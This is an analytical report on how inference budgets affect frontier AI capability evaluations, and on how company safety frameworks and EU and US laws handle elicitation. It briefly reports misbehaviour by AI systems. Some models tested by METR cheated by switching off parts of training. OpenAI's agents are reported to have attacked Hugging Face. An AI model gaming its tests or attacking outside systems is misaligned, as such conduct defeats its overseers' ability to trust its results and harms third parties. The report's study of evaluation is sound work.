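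*MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, is a benchmark of much longer tasks. The model has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. The MirrorCode leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. In an earlier configuration with no time limit, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

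Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. A $10 spending cap would have ended the run after about 4% of the $251 had been spent, and the tester would have recorded a failure.

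According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, even with these budgets. Epoch also warns that the programs are open source and that models have probably seen the originals in training. Memorisation can't explain all the results, because models recreated several programs that Epoch's memorisation screen had cleared and failed on some that it had flagged. Still, the $251 is not a reliable estimate of what it would cost to build something new of the same size.

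### The effect on time horizons

AISI's July post also reports how a model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, the length of task it completes four times out of five, changes with the budget. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon of one recent model, which AISI does not name, rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

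Increasing the budget 20 times made the horizon six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only limit, an exponent of at most 1 would mean a horizon at least 20 times as long. Models must therefore also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as an early mistake that they never notice.

The 2-hour figure may be slightly too low. AISI counted a task as failed if the model had not solved it by the 2.5-millionth token of a longer run, rather than running the models separately with small budgets. A model nearing the end of its budget might hurry and submit what it has. METR points out that cutting runs off in this way matches separate runs only if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. In METR's own data, some models' scores jump near the end of the budget, when the scaffold reminds them to submit. METR doesn't know how large the effect is in general, but it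 would have to be enormous to account for the difference between 2 hours and 14.

The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI had previously estimated that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tests at 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9 months.

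If a company forecasts capability to decide when its next model will need stronger safeguards, a forecast based on small evaluation budgets would underestimate both the current level of capability and how fast it is rising.

### Why newer models gain more

AISI says older models plateaued early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. Extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. A model that can detect an error and backtrack benefits more from another 10 million tokens.

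*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* breaks the improvement down into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six, including the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, mainly on the harder problems. A small budget can therefore hide the difference between two generations, because they may do equally well on the easy tasks that fit within it and differ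 on hard tasks that need more tokens.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, the later each of the ten models was released, the more steeply its success rose with the budget, almost without exception. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, there was little or no such link. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A company therefore can't assume that a new model is at least as good as its predecessor at a particular dangerous task, or that the older model is safe because the new one failed.

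Newer models also get more out of a single long run. The researchers compared one run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs that shared the same total, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On average, splitting the budget helped on every benchmark outside cybersecurity, but it helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, though with only 12 problems this could partly be chance.

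In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that performance on a single attempt typically levels off as the attempt gets longer, even where making more attempts continues to produce more successes. An evaluator who increases only the length or only the number of attempts may therefore reach a plateau that increasing the other would overcome.

### Cheap feedback

AISI found the strongest gains where models could check their own work, as they can in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. When an exploit fails, the model can often use the error message to decide what to try next, so later attempts can improve.

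Learning whether each answer was right helped models more on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools to check their answers, than on SWE-Bench Pro. When models could answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, their eventual success rate was 25.2 points higher than on their first answer with this feedback, and 9.3 points higher without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

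On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on how many tasks the models eventually solved, probably because models can already run code and see the result on both benchmarks. But on TerminalBench, models with feedback got 90% of the benefit of answering again within 5 answers, while models without it needed up to 14.

The cyber data come only from runs in which models found out whether they had succeeded. Such feedback is realistic for an attack on a computer, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

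AISI expects that compute may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but it treats this as an open question. In laboratory biology, for example, a person who follows a model's protocol may wait days or weeks to find out whether it worked, and a failure may not show which step was wrong. None of the seven benchmarks tests laboratory biology.

The closest is HealthBench, which is less flat than its place in the table suggests. The gain of 0.3 points is for longer single runs. The researchers also split the budget into ten separate attempts and counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. With this approach, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, and the benefit began at a total budget of only about 23,000 tokens. The models could evidently produce better answers than they usually gave, but someone had to pick those answers out from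 the other attempts.

For biology, then, the limit may be the user's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. An experienced virologist could perhaps reject eight of ten suggested protocols just by reading them, while a novice would have to try them in the laboratory. If so, a few dollars of inference might help the expert considerably, while $10,000 might help the novice little more than the first dollar did. To measure this, testers would need to vary the user's skill as well as the number of tokens.

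AI research falls between the two. Code gives quick feedback, but a training experiment takes time and uses expensive computers. METR has measured this with the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model improves something at least as much as a human would with the same money. It tested models on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that individual models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while humans have put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the problem so far.

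A model past that horizon may still be improving, but a human would achieve more with the same money. METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and some of the models it tested tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. With these models, at least, an AI company could not speed up progress on a problem like NanoGPT just by spending money on inference instead of researchers.

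## What do company frameworks and laws say about evaluation budgets?

Companies rarely commit to spending a particular amount on bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic gave figures in 2023 and removed them a year later. Most other companies promise to test for a model's full capabilities, or to match an attacker whose resources they describe briefly. California and the EU both let companies choose their own thresholds, though the EU also sets some conditions for the tests.

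METR checked twelve frameworks in December 2025 for a commitment on elicitation, meaning an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them. Seven companies had made one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such commitment. METR also notes that these two rely on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most of the others. The commitment would be most useful in their frameworks, because a company can easily get a low benchmark score by testing on a small budget.

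### A budget tied to the cost of training

In the first of the nine published versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed its own at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. It counted as level 3 even if it could do these things only after further work, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, adding tools or improving prompts, as long as that work cost less than 1% of the model's training cost.

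Anthropic made the elicitation budget part of the definition of the threshold because it was concerned about theft. Somebody who stole a model could almost certainly fine-tune away its refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so a model could be at level 3 even if it refused every dangerous request.

Training cost is an odd basis for this figure, though. If a model costs $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million. If a more efficient company trains an equally capable model for $10 million, 1% is $100,000. The second company has to consider a tenth as much elicitation, even though its model is no safer and the people who might steal it have no less money to spend. Anthropic also didn't make clear whether the 1% included the cost of running the model many times on one task.

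It was more exact about its tests for autonomy. An appendix listed five sample tasks, such as getting free access to a web service by exploiting a flaw in its database, and set these rules:

- Each task should take a human expert about two to eight hours.
- The model gets ten tries at each task and passes if it succeeds once.
- Each try can use up to roughly $1,000 of inference, about what the expert would cost for eight hours.
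- The model meets the threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks.

Testers could stop an attempt early if the model was clearly making no progress. They also had to raise the budget to account for known improvements in inference or elicitation that they had not yet implemented. Someone then had to read the records to work out why the model had failed, in case it had given up or got stuck in a loop.

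This is close to what critics such as Noam Brown now ask for. The budget was also large compared with those of many software benchmarks, which still cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Five tasks with ten tries each could cost up to $50,000.

Even so, a model could fall far short of the threshold and still be useful to someone with more money. Suppose tries are independent and the model has the same chance of success on every task. If it succeeds on 7% of tries, it has about an even chance of meeting the threshold. If it succeeds on 1% of tries, that chance is less than 1%. But someone who spent $100,000 on 100 tries at one task would have a 63% chance of success. A result from testing at $10,000 per task therefore doesn't hold for someone with ten times as much to spend.

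Anthropic also planned to stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it discovered after release that it had under-elicited the model and that the model could pass the tests.

### Why Anthropic dropped the figures

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, replaced specifics such as the 1% figure with two general requirements, according to the changelog in the current policy. The company would match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, and it would informally estimate how further scaling and research might change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on.

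That complaint about the 1% figure is reasonable, and the attacker's effort is a better reference point than the cost of training. But Anthropic could have kept a figure and updated it, as it has updated much of the policy. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell how much attacker effort the company thought it had to match.

Anthropic (2026) published a review of its first year under the policy alongside version 2.0. It admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, where the tester takes the best of several answers. The company thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Both techniques are simple to apply, so a spending requirement alone would not have guaranteed a thorough test.

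The review also covered the interval between evaluations. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This gave testers more time just as the policy stopped specifying how much money to spend. However, a company can now go longer without noticing that better scaffolds or fine-tuning have made an existing model more capable.

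### "Realistic attackers"

Version 2.2, from May 2025, stated the new approach more fully. It required Anthropic to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model when they had "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers".

The word "extrapolate" makes this more practical, because researchers only had to spend enough to predict what an attacker would achieve, not as much as the attacker would spend. If a model's success rate rises steadily between $100 and $10,000, for example, a tester might be able to estimate its success rate at $1 million. But Anthropic set no limit on how far a tester could extrapolate, so the wording would allow a prediction from $10,000 to $10 million as well as a much safer one from $10,000 to $20,000.

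The company said more about what an attacker can do. Testers had to assume attackers might get around a model's safeguards or steal its weights, so they had to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

A footnote described the techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" as those that don't require confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. This restricts the attacker's methods more than their spending. A group with an ordinary account and plenty of money could buy an enormous number of tokens without building any infrastructure.

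The attacker also varied with the threshold. One threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the next concerned moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Under Anthropic's wording, the second threshold therefore required more elicitation effort than the first, but the company could decide how much more.

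### Who has to prove what

Version 2.2 also reduced the incentive to choose a small budget. It required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards.

By contrast, in the framework that METR examined, Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold.

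Suppose a company tests a model with $100 per task and sees it fail, but the model's success rate on easier tasks is still rising. Amazon's rule would not require further safeguards, because the tests have not demonstrated that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's rule would require the company to explain why an attacker with more money would also fail. If it had no good explanation, it would have to apply the safeguards or run a larger test. Spending too little on testing therefore gives a company a more favourable result under Amazon's rule and a less favourable one under Anthropic's.

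In practice the difference may be smaller, because Anthropic also decided for itself whether its evidence was good enough. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) made the final decision.

### What remains in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports than on fixed testing rules. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no section on elicitation, and the word appears only in the changelog entry about dropping the 1% figure. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's promise to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, for example through capability evaluations.

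Some thresholds have become more specific about resources. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons involves a team with millions of dollars. The model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would need to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the team's money would go on inference. The description would fit a team that spent $50,000 on running the model and the rest on a laboratory, or one that spent $2 million on running the model.

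The threshold for automated research addresses running costs more directly. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the threshold. This resembles METR's expenditure horizon, except that Anthropic allows the model to cost up to five times as much as the humans.

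The factor of 5 limits what the model may cost to run, but doesn't set a minimum that Anthropic must spend on testing it. To show that a model falls short, the company would still need to test whether a larger budget, up to that limit, would let it do the work.

Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. This criterion requires no elicitation budget because it depends on observed or expected progress. However, by the time anyone could observe the doubling, the company would already have spent some time using models that automate research.

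### OpenAI: matching the adversary

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no figure for compute, money or time. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. Under the framework, testers should use the system's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning.

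The most capable setting is a product limit on a single attempt. An attacker can make a thousand attempts, so a company could test at this setting, as instructed, and still use a small fraction of an attacker's budget. The requirement to approximate the adversary covers this gap only if the threat model includes the adversary's budget.

OpenAI's thresholds describe the adversary mainly by skill. The High level for biological and chemical weapons concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. One part of the Critical level concerns experts. Neither description includes a budget, so the framework treats a novice with $500 the same as one with $500,000, although the second can afford many more attempts and perhaps a laboratory in which to check them.

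AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is right, but the framework has no rule for how large a margin below a threshold is enough.

OpenAI may soon change its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing framework, and it appears not to have published a replacement by late November.

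OpenAI's practices have since changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on November 18, describes new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could include an argument about the attacker's budget, but only if OpenAI chooses to require one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

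The other large developers also give no figures, but their wording differs. These descriptions apply to the framework versions that METR examined in December 2025.

Google DeepMind's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors". This describes the actors' resources instead of their skill. An evaluator needs to know those resources to choose a budget, but the company gives no range for them. When eliciting a model's capabilities, the company aims to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. Those people are mostly ordinary developers, and an attacker may put much more effort into a single task than they would.

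Meta considers the most varied set of attackers. Its chemical and biological scenarios range from small cells with low or moderate skill to a group with "extensive resources" that wants to develop a new biological agent. Meta tries to account for the tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use. Doing so consistently would mean testing the same model at several budgets.

Microsoft's framework comes closest to version 2.2 of Anthropic's. Microsoft wants testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the actors in the relevant threat model. But its weapons thresholds distinguish those actors by education, from little skill to a PhD, so testers would have to work out the actors' budgets themselves. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing.

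Amazon plans to test a model's maximum capability. This is the most demanding wording of the five, and also the hardest to apply, because Amazon doesn't say when testers may stop if a model's success rate is still rising.

xAI makes no commitment on elicitation, according to METR. Its 1-in-20 rule tests refusals, so spending more to improve the model's answers would not necessarily affect the result. A determined user could still ask each question many times with different wording, and a fair test would need to say how many attempts count.

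The table compares the frameworks, with Anthropic's earlier versions for reference.

| Framework | Amount stated | Whose resources matter | Effort required in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Less than 1% of training cost; about $1,000 per try in autonomy tests | Somebody who steals and fine-tunes the model | Best techniques known to the company |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | None | "Realistic attackers" | Enough to extrapolate to them |
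| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | "Millions of dollars" for novel weapons; five times human cost for research | A well-resourced team; Anthropic itself | "Significant effort" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None | The adversary in the threat model | Most capable settings and best available scaffolds |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None | "Low to medium resourced actors" in one threshold | Suitable scaffolding |
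| Meta | None | Actors from small cells to groups with "extensive resources" | Tools and scaffolds the actor might use |
| Microsoft | None | Actors in the threat model | Enough to extrapolate to them |
| Amazon | None | Malicious actors in general | Maximum capability |
| xAI | None | None in its benchmark rule | None |

The first version of Anthropic's framework is the only one that states how much testers could spend on each attempt. The "millions of dollars" in version 3.4 refers to the attacker's budget, and Anthropic does not promise to test with that amount.

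The industry's shared guidance does not settle how much testers should spend on an evaluation. A tester could follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice on refusals and sandbagging and still stop at $10 per task.

### What an auditor could check

The autonomy tests in the first version of Anthropic's framework would have been fairly easy to audit, because the company's records would show how many tries the model had and how much each one cost. The 1% clause would have been harder to check, since the auditor would also need to know the cost of training, which companies usually keep secret.

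With version 2.2, the auditor would have had to judge whether Anthropic had chosen a realistic attacker and extrapolated sensibly. That judgment takes expertise, and two competent auditors might disagree. They could at least have examined the Capability Report, in which Anthropic had to explain why the threshold was sufficiently far away.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside scrutiny. In the first, Anthropic commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The third party doesn't judge whether the outcome was right, so it could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without considering whether the tests behind them were large enough.

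The other kind is an external review of a risk report, which covers the quality of the company's analysis. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and they can publish their disagreements. This review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report omits information readers need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one. A good reviewer would ask about the budget, but the policy gives no figure to compare the answer with.

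An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's testers used the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but would again have to judge whether the testers approximated the adversary. xAI's rule is the easiest to check, since an auditor with access to the model and the questions could repeat the benchmark, but it is also the least connected to what an attacker could achieve.

### The EU's Code of Practice

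Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to METR's extract from the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must define risk tiers by what their models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company decides where each tier begins.

A regulator could use the requirement that tiers be measurable to ask a company what budget it had in mind, because it is hard to call a tier measurable if the result changes with the tester's budget. The rule doesn't mention budgets, however, so a company could reply that a clear description and a documented test are enough.

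The Code's appendix on evaluations requires signatories to use elicitation methods, such as adjusting test-time compute, that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. They must also give their evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

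The Code's safety and security chapter requires more than most companies promise in their own frameworks, because it combines a standard based on the attacker with a duty to pay for the tests. xAI signed the chapter in 2025 and so took on elicitation duties that its own framework lacks. Meta declined to sign the Code.

"Adequate" still doesn't specify an amount, but an auditor could ask which attacker the company considered, what resources it assumed that attacker had, and how much compute the evaluation team received. If the company assumed an attacker with $1 million but tested at $100 per task without trying to extrapolate, that would be good evidence of a breach. If it assumed an attacker with $1,000, the auditor would first have to argue that the assumption was unreasonable.

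### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. As METR quotes the law, a developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It lets each developer decide what level of capability to use as a threshold and how large the evaluation budget should be.

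New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. These laws resemble the companies' own policies, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for both state laws and the EU AI Act.

The most important effect of California's law is that it makes a company's published promises legally binding. If a company promised to give a model ten tries at $1,000 each but gave it three at $50, an investigator could show the violation from the company's records. If the company promised only to make a sufficient effort, the investigator would have to prove that three tries at $50 were insufficient. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep figures out of the framework, even if the company's testers already use them.

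An auditor would also have to check which document contains a promise about elicitation. California may be unable to enforce a promise in a company's better-known safety policy unless the company repeats it in the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic deals with legal definitions such as California's in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach but adds that this includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

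## How have companies handled budgets when they tested and released models?

In some safety reports, Google has published how many attempts its models had at each hacking challenge, but in another it gave no budget figures. OpenAI mentioned its Astra model's token efficiency when explaining why the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The sharpest public argument about budgets began in February 2026, after Google released a much higher-scoring version of a product without publishing safety results for it.

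### A better mode, and no safety report

Deep Think is a setting in which a Gemini model uses more computation to reason before it answers. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the post announcing an upgrade to the setting, reports a score of 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.5% three months earlier, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The upgraded mode also scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. On the day of the announcement, Google released it to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies that wanted to build it into their own software.

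The announcement contained no results on dangerous capabilities. Google had been more careful in November, when it gave safety testers access to the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think before subscribers got it. But its published account of that testing was very short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports in one sentence that frontier safety evaluations in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with those for the ordinary model.

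Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, the safety document that companies usually publish with a new model. He thought it would be "nuts" not to have produced one after such a jump in capabilities. He also argued that if a company that publishes nothing escapes scrutiny while its competitors are scrutinized for the risks they disclose, companies will learn to disclose less.

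The main source for Google's reply is a summary in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. After correcting an initial statement, Google said the upgrade's extra capability did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but said it was unacceptable both to delay and to claim that they weren't required.

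Google's position is hard to reconcile with its earlier practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The report makes no exception for an increase that comes from inference compute. Google could argue that an upgrade might raise puzzle and exam scores without improving the kind of performance that matters for weapons or hacking, but it would have to test the upgrade to find out, and publish the results for outsiders to know.

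### Could anyone have built the same thing?

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who later wrote the June essay on test-time compute, thought the critics were missing the point. He believed anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more inference could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. Companies wrote most of their frameworks around 2023, when extra inference made little difference. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 scored very differently on the hardest tests at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

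Brown suggested that developers should ask what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. He argued that if they had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, the release of Deep Think would probably have changed little about safety, apart from giving casual users access to good scaffolds.

Brown named ARC-AGI as one of the few benchmarks that already account for cost. Its organisers publish a price beside each score. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released soon after the Deep Think upgrade, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% at $3.47. The prices show that Google's model didn't win by spending more. But $0.96 is about a thousandth of the $1,000 he had in mind, and a published price doesn't show how the model would perform with a much larger budget.

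Mowshowitz replied to Brown that Google should have tested its scaffold separately if it was appreciably better than what users could already build. If it was not, he argued, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of scaffold when it first released the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI should have done the same with their own models.

He also argued that much of the cost of using more inference is in working out how to use it well. A criminal group that has to develop its own scaffold might pay an engineer $50,000 before it could spend $1,000 effectively on a single question. If a company sells the finished scaffold as a product, the group pays only the $1,000. Selling the scaffold doesn't change the model's best possible performance, but it lets far more people afford it.

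Brown and Mowshowitz disagree less than it first seems. Brown had already mentioned casual users as an exception, which he treated as minor. It is minor for a threshold about well-funded states, which can hire engineers, but it matters much more for thresholds about novices, who may be unable to build a good scaffold with the money they have. Mowshowitz is right that safety currently depends a good deal on such practical obstacles, and a company that removes one should find out what happens without it.

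### The upgrade was also a new model

The upgrade turned out to run Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Google had not yet released under its own name. Both sides of the argument had wrongly assumed that it was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold or more inference.

This undermines Brown's defence of the release, because an outsider could have built an excellent scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro but could not have used Gemini 3.1 Pro in it. Google's claim that no new assessment was required also looks weaker, because subscribers were using a new underlying model before Google had published any safety results for it.

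The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that the new model contributed more than Deep Think did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, and the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%, so 46 of the 53.5 points gained didn't require Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used roughly the same number of tokens as its predecessor on a separate collection of benchmarks, which suggests that most of its improvement didn't come from longer reasoning. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion more tentatively, because Google had published different benchmarks for the two releases.

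This is only one benchmark, and Deep Think might have contributed more on top of a weaker model. Still, the episode is a poor example of the danger people first took it to illustrate, that a company could use compute to make an unchanged model more capable. It better shows why a safety report should specify both the model and how it was run, because without that information even well-informed critics couldn't tell which had changed.

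### More thinking, worse value

Google published its assessment later in February, in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). It ran a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode and concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. The model reached an alert threshold only in cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini models had already reached it. An alert threshold is a lower level that warns that a model might cross a critical capability level before the next assessment.

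For cybersecurity, Google compared the model with and without Deep Think. It reported that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think once inference costs were taken into account, and that Deep Think showed no sign of greater capability even at high levels of inference.

The first finding makes sense given how Google thinks about cyber risk. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers, and estimated how far AI could reduce those costs. On this view, a model is dangerous to the extent that it makes attacks cheaper. For example, if a stage of an attack costs $50,000 in skilled labour, a model that can do it for $5,000 saves the attacker $45,000, but a model that needs $60,000 of inference saves the attacker nothing.

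That comparison works only for attackers who can hire people. Some can't find anyone with the right skills, or don't want to risk being reported by someone they approach. Others need the job done in an hour. A state may not care whether it spends $50,000 or $60,000. For all of these attackers, what matters is whether the model can do the job at all, so Google's second finding is more important.

A likely explanation for that finding is that hacking depends on feedback from the target, which extra thinking can't supply. Google says the Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think considers several hypotheses at once, which should help more with a hard mathematics problem than with hacking.

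If Google's results are correct, Brown was partly right. In cybersecurity at least, releasing Deep Think does not seem to have given attackers anything they couldn't get from the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro once that was available. But the results don't resolve his larger question of how much the ordinary model would improve with longer runs or more attempts. An attacker who learned that Deep Think was poor value would sensibly spend the money on running the ordinary model more.

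Google must have tested at more than one level of inference to reach its conclusion, but the card gives no token count, dollar amount or capability curve. Readers therefore can't tell whether "high levels" means ten times the usual budget or a thousand times. The card also doesn't show whether performance without Deep Think had stopped rising. Mowshowitz thought the brief summary was far better than nothing but set a very poor precedent for a frontier model.

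### Google's earlier reports

Google had disclosed much more in August 2025, when it released the first public version of Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is a separate 20-page document, and about half of it covers dangerous capabilities. Google said it ran full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" between this model and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. Google initially took the opposite position on the upgrade six months later.

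The tests included capture-the-flag exercises at three levels of difficulty. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It reported using 10 or 20 attempts for one set of challenges and between 32 and 50 for another. The model solved all 13 medium challenges in the first set but only 3 of the 13 hard ones.

For AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a collection of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a skilled engineer several hours, but left out the two that require internet access. According to its Gemini 3 Pro report, each model gets a total of 32 hours per task, divided into 16 attempts of two hours. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample.

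Google made one exception, for a task where the model can't see its own score. The model couldn't choose its best attempt, so Google used the average instead. This sensibly avoids crediting a model for successes that nobody could have recognised.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each hacking challenge | 10 to 50 | 10 to 200 | Not stated |
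| Budget for each AI research task | At least 20 attempts, scored as a 32-hour total | 16 attempts of two hours | Not stated |
| Treatment of Deep Think | The whole card is about it | One sentence in the model card | Main focus of the evaluation |
| Effect of inference cost on cyber results | Not stated | Not stated in the model card | Deep Think is worse value, with no figures |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on its methods, so Google may have used the same numbers of attempts again. The card does not confirm this, though Google could easily have said so if it did.

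Research attempts were limited to two hours, but time is a poor measure of spending for a mode like Deep Think. A model that follows ten lines of reasoning at once can use ten times as many tokens in the same time. Google's threshold for automated research concerns whether a model could replace a research team at roughly comparable cost, so a reader would need to know what the 32 hours cost to compare a result with that threshold.

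With Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 matches a carefully prepared human solution. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google judged this below its alert threshold. That may well be reasonable, since these tasks are short and well-defined compared with running a research programme. But a model that beats the human solution for $50 is much closer to replacing a research team at comparable cost than one that needs $50,000 to do it.

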